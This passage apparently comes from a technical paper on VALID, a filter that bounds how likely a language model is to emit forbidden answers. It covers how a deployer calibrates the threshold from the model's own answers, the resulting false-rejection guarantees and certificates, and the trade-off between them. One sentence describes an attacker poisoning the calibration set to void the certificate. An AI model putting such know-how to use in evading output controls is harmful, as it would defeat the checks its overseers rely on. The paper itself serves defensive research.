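VALID can have both guarantees if the deployer sets k from calibration answers instead of starting from a target ε. The deployer has L answer n in-domain prompts once each and computes each answer's log ratio per token. With n = 50 and α = 0.05, k is the second-highest of these values. VALID then rejects a new in-domain proposal with probability at most 3.9 per cent, provided that the new prompt and answer are exchangeable with the calibration ones. The calibration answers need to come from L and not from a dataset, because the medical filter separated dataset answers much better than answers L generated.

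The usual certificate, T × 2^(kN) × G(y), holds for this k even if the calibration data are unrepresentative. If users' writing changes, the false rejection rate may rise well above α while the certificate remains valid. If an attacker plants strange answers in the calibration set, k may become so high that the certificate is useless, but anyone who computes the certificate will see this.

Either kind of randomisation can be added without losing the guarantee for small input changes or the one for false rejections. At the same k, the randomised rule has the same certificate as the hard rule and rejects no more in-domain text. Using the randomised p-value is equivalent to setting k to the second-highest calibration value 45 per cent of the time and to the third-highest otherwise. The certificate for the second-highest value covers both.

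But the deployer can't choose α and ε independently. Suppose the second-highest calibration value, which sets k, is 2.9 bits per token. The invented 12-token forbidden answer, with a guide probability of 0.03 per token, then has a single-attempt certificate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. To reach 10⁻⁹, the deployer would have to lower k to 2.57 and give up the promised false rejection rate. If six of the 50 calibration answers lie above 2.57, the new rate is probably about 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 24 per cent.
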